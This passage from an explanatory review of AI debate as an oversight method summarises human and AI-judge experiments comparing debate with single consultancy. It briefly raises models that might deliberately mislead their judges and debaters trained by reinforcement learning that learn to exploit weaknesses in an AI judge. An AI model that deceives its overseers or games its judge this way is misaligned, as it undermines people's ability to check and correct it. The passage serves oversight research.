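A genuine quotation can still mislead a judge. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* includes a question about an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged. That line is in the story, but it fits both answers. The rebuttal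 quoted another line, in which the masters only want to "question and examine" the captives, and added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Software can verify that quotation but not the claim about bounty hunters, because no quotation proves that something is absent. The judge has to infer the absence from the other side's failure to quote any mention of them.

Verified quotations therefore work best when someone has a motive to find the ones that an advocate left out. Human consultants in the Michael experiment quoted more new text per round than two debaters did together (402 characters to 362), yet they still deceived judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. An opponent would have had good reason to supply it, as Swisa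 did with the earlier nail buffers.

Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of debate's advantage in these experiments comes from debaters showing the judge parts of a text the judge hasn't seen. That would also explain the early failures, because judges who could search the story had less need for debaters to supply evidence. An annotator comparing two legal memos may have every relevant document but lack the skill to use them. Experiments that hide the story from the judge don't show whether debate would help that annotator.

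### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people already have views about vaccines and masks, unlike the plot of an obscure science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advocates and cited reference sources. The judges gave an answer before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

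| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 56.0% |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points for skeptics, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Because each person judged several claims, the 448 sessions provide less evidence than sessions with 448 different people would.

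Mainstream judges did worst when a lone consultant disagreed with their first answer. In those 116 sessions, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but the judges changed their minds in two-thirds of these sessions. They yielded somewhat more often to a consultant who was right (31 of 40 sessions, or 78%) than to one who was wrong (46 of 76, or 61%). Their accuracy still fell because they had usually been right at first, so most of the consultants who contradicted them were wrong.

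Skeptics handled the same situation better. They yielded to a correct consultant 72% of the time and to an incorrect one 39% of the time, so disagreement raised their accuracy from 59.8% to 65.4%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are more used to testing what an authority tells them, though the experiment wasn't designed to show that.

Hearing an opponent mainly kept judges from being talked out of the truth. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard only one advocate. Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, but not by much in absolute terms. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than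 the consultancy result.

### Debate without verified quotations

The newest human experiment removed the reference texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten details from each of ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and synthetic embryos, and wrote a true and a false statement about each detail. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one detail and promised not to look anything up. The team analyzed 507 human decisions across all versions of the experiment.

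One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them. The false statement was that the government had funded research and then given up, and the debater defending it replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The logic is quite good and fails only because Concorde existed. The other debater pointed this out, but a participant who had never heard of Concorde had to take one side's word for it.

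Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), with 19 people switching to the right answer and four switching away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

This is good evidence that debate changed minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that it made people accurate. The debate group ended with 53 of 92 answers right (57.6%), and coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The other group ended at 48.75%, and the gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance. The groups differed mostly in how much their scores changed, and the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

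Carro and colleagues also began by asking everyone a broader question, such as whether humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. Among people with the right general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% after a debate. People with the wrong general belief improved much more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right. If many such people voted on the same question, the majority would probably still be wrong, though by a smaller margin than before the debate.

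Another 89 people read a debate about one detail and then answered a question about a different detail of the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question beforehand. This was not significantly better than guessing (adjusted p = 1.0, 95% interval 49% to 67%), though the team describes the benefit as transferring. The group scored about as well as the people who answered the same question twice, but that doesn't show the benefit transferred, because with groups this small the data are compatible with a gap of 13 points either way.

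Pooling judges' answers helped a little. When the team grouped judges of the same debate in threes and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a largely overlapping sample, single judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges of that accuracy should reach about 67% by majority vote. The groups probably fell short because people who read the same clever argument tend to make the same mistake. Letting the judges discuss the debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

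### Does consultancy make debate look good?

Nobody would build an assistant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a consultant is right with probability $h$, and that judges reach the right answer with probability $a_1$ when the consultant is right and $a_0$ when the consultant is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

$$A(h) = h\,a_1 + (1-h)\,a_0$$

Across all sessions of the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended up right in 183 of the 218 where the consultant was right (84%) and in 86 of the 230 where the consultant was wrong (37%). If the consultant is right half the time ($h = 0.50$), judges are right about 61% of the time, well below the 70% that debate achieved. The two methods tie at $h = 0.70$, and consultancy leads by 72% to 70% at $h = 0.75$. These estimates crudely assume that judges would react to a more reliable consultant in the same way, when they would presumably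 trust it more. But a judge who always deferred to a consultant who is right 75% of the time would also be right 75% of the time, so the comparison still favors consultancy.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with that kind of consultant in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard questions, on medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with an AI model whose answers were right on three of the four, and the researchers told them it was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. That half answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The difference in improvement between the groups wasn't significant, and neither group beat the model's 75%.

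On questions the model got wrong, people who had read arguments for each answer were less likely to go along with the model and were more accurate. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis, but Recchia and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with AI models as judges.

The second experiment shows how hard it is to get people to give up a first answer. Each of 106 freelancers saw the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and bonuses for correct answers didn't prevent this. The likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and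 a person who confirms those may feel that the whole answer is correct. Half of the group also had a list of questions that the model had written to help people test its answer, but the list didn't help. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about as often as the freelancers who saw one, and two of the ten were more accurate than all 106 freelancers.

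Whether consultancy is an unfair baseline depends on which mistakes matter. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, and judges behave as they did in the COVID-19 experiment. Suppose also that the debate judges are equally accurate whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 157 | 120 | 277 |
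| Debate | 75 | 224 | 299 |

Judges make slightly fewer mistakes overall with consultancy than with debate, but they accept twice as many wrong answers. Someone who wants a quick answer from a mostly reliable assistant is better off with consultancy. A developer using the judgments to train a model may well prefer debate, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only wastes some training. The worst-case baseline is also reasonable for anyone worried that a future model might deliberately mislead its judges.

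In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern AI consultant that chose its own answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't an example, because its consultants argued for assigned statements that were often false.

Single consultancy also differs from debate in that the judge hears only one side. To separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added "double consultancy," in which the judge reads one case for each answer but the advocates never respond to each other. On the harder questions, their AI judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On the easier ones, it was right 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%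 of the time. Most of the benefit came from having a case for each answer, and on easy questions nearly all of it did. Judges of one-round debates also did as well as judges of two-round ones. If human judges benefit similarly, an annotation company could show them two short opposing cases and skip the rebuttals, which would be much cheaper, but the null result in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* is a reason not to assume they do.

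### What AI judges can show about people

Researchers like AI judges because they can judge thousands of debates overnight. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on many tasks and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

Elasky and colleagues have since found that hearing both sides can help even when no information is hidden from the judge. Their judges saw the whole programming or logic problem and the proposed answer. Compared with hearing only a consultant defend its own solution, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. In the other two pairs, judges did less of their own checking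 after hearing the critic. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable. These results cover only five pairs, which is too few to establish a general rule.

For people, these results only suggest what to test. A critique probably helps someone who can run the code or redo the sum, and is probably just one more opinion to someone who can't. But the size of any effect has to be measured with human judges, because people and models respond differently to the same debates. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read debates that helped people, though the drop wasn't quite significant. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could add less new information and had more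 chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Giving AI judges human-like beliefs or backgrounds didn't make them match human judges. When the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false general belief, its accuracy on the details fell from 13% to 8% after debates, whereas people who started with a false belief more than doubled theirs. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with invented personal backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the humans they were imitating.

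### The truth or the better advocate

As AI models become more persuasive, judges might do better because the truthful side argues better, or worse because the other side does too. A small model shows why the answer could differ between debate and consultancy. Give an advocate's case an appeal of $s + t$ if the answer is true and $s - t$ if it is false, where $s$ is the advocate's skill and $t$ is how much the truth helps. A judge believes a lone consultant with probability $\sigma(s+t)$ or $\sigma(s-t)$, using the same logistic curve as before. In a debate between equally skilled advocates, the judge compares the two cases and the skill cancels out:

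$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big((s+t) - (s-t)\big) = \sigma(2t)$$

With $t = 1$, this gives the following.

| Skill $s$ | Judge believes a consultant who is right | Judge believes a consultant who is wrong | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 52% | 88% |

A very persuasive consultant convinces the judge of everything, so accuracy sinks toward 50%. In the debate, greater skill on both sides changes nothing.

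The experiments match the first half of this prediction, but debate did better than the second half predicts. Khan and colleagues compared advocates of varying persuasiveness, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. In terms of the model, $t$ must have grown along with $s$, so the stronger debaters gained more from having the truth on their side. The same may be true of humans. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, though differences of that size could be chance. Debate may also have done well because developers had trained these language models to be honest, which would make them unusually poor at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility and say it is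 unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

Debate can still fail in this model if the advocates are unequally skilled. If the advocate for the false side is better by 2 units of skill, the judge does no better than chance. Experimenters avoid this by using two copies of one AI model, and a developer could do the same. But an AI model may not be equally good at both jobs, since finding the flaw in an argument is a different task from building one. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. By the researchers' later classification, only 8% of the mistakes involved a judge swayed by rhetoric and style. Surface features seem to have been a minor problem in these debates, where judges had plenty of time and a stake in being right.

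For some questions, $t$ may be zero or negative because the false answer sounds right. In those cases, neither matching the advocates nor adding judges helps. In 29% of the misjudged debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition that the judge already held. The participants in the 2026 experiment who started with a false general belief and remained mostly wrong may be another example.

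Some evidence also suggests that truth helps less than one would hope when people are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which an AI model argued for a true or a false answer. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the model was equally persuasive either way, and people who don't know the answer are the ones who most need a debate. The model was less able to persuade people of a falsehood when they were already confident of the truth, but confidence was an unreliable protection, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. The people in these conversations heard no opponent, who might have restored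 some of truth's advantage by exposing false steps.

Training the debaters could make the judge more or less accurate. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which reinforcement learning on debates made answers to maths problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge. They also cite a study in which training with debate led to less of this exploitation than training with ordinary AI feedback. In the human experiments, the AI debaters had never trained on their judges' decisions, so they had no opportunity to learn which false arguments those people tend to believe.
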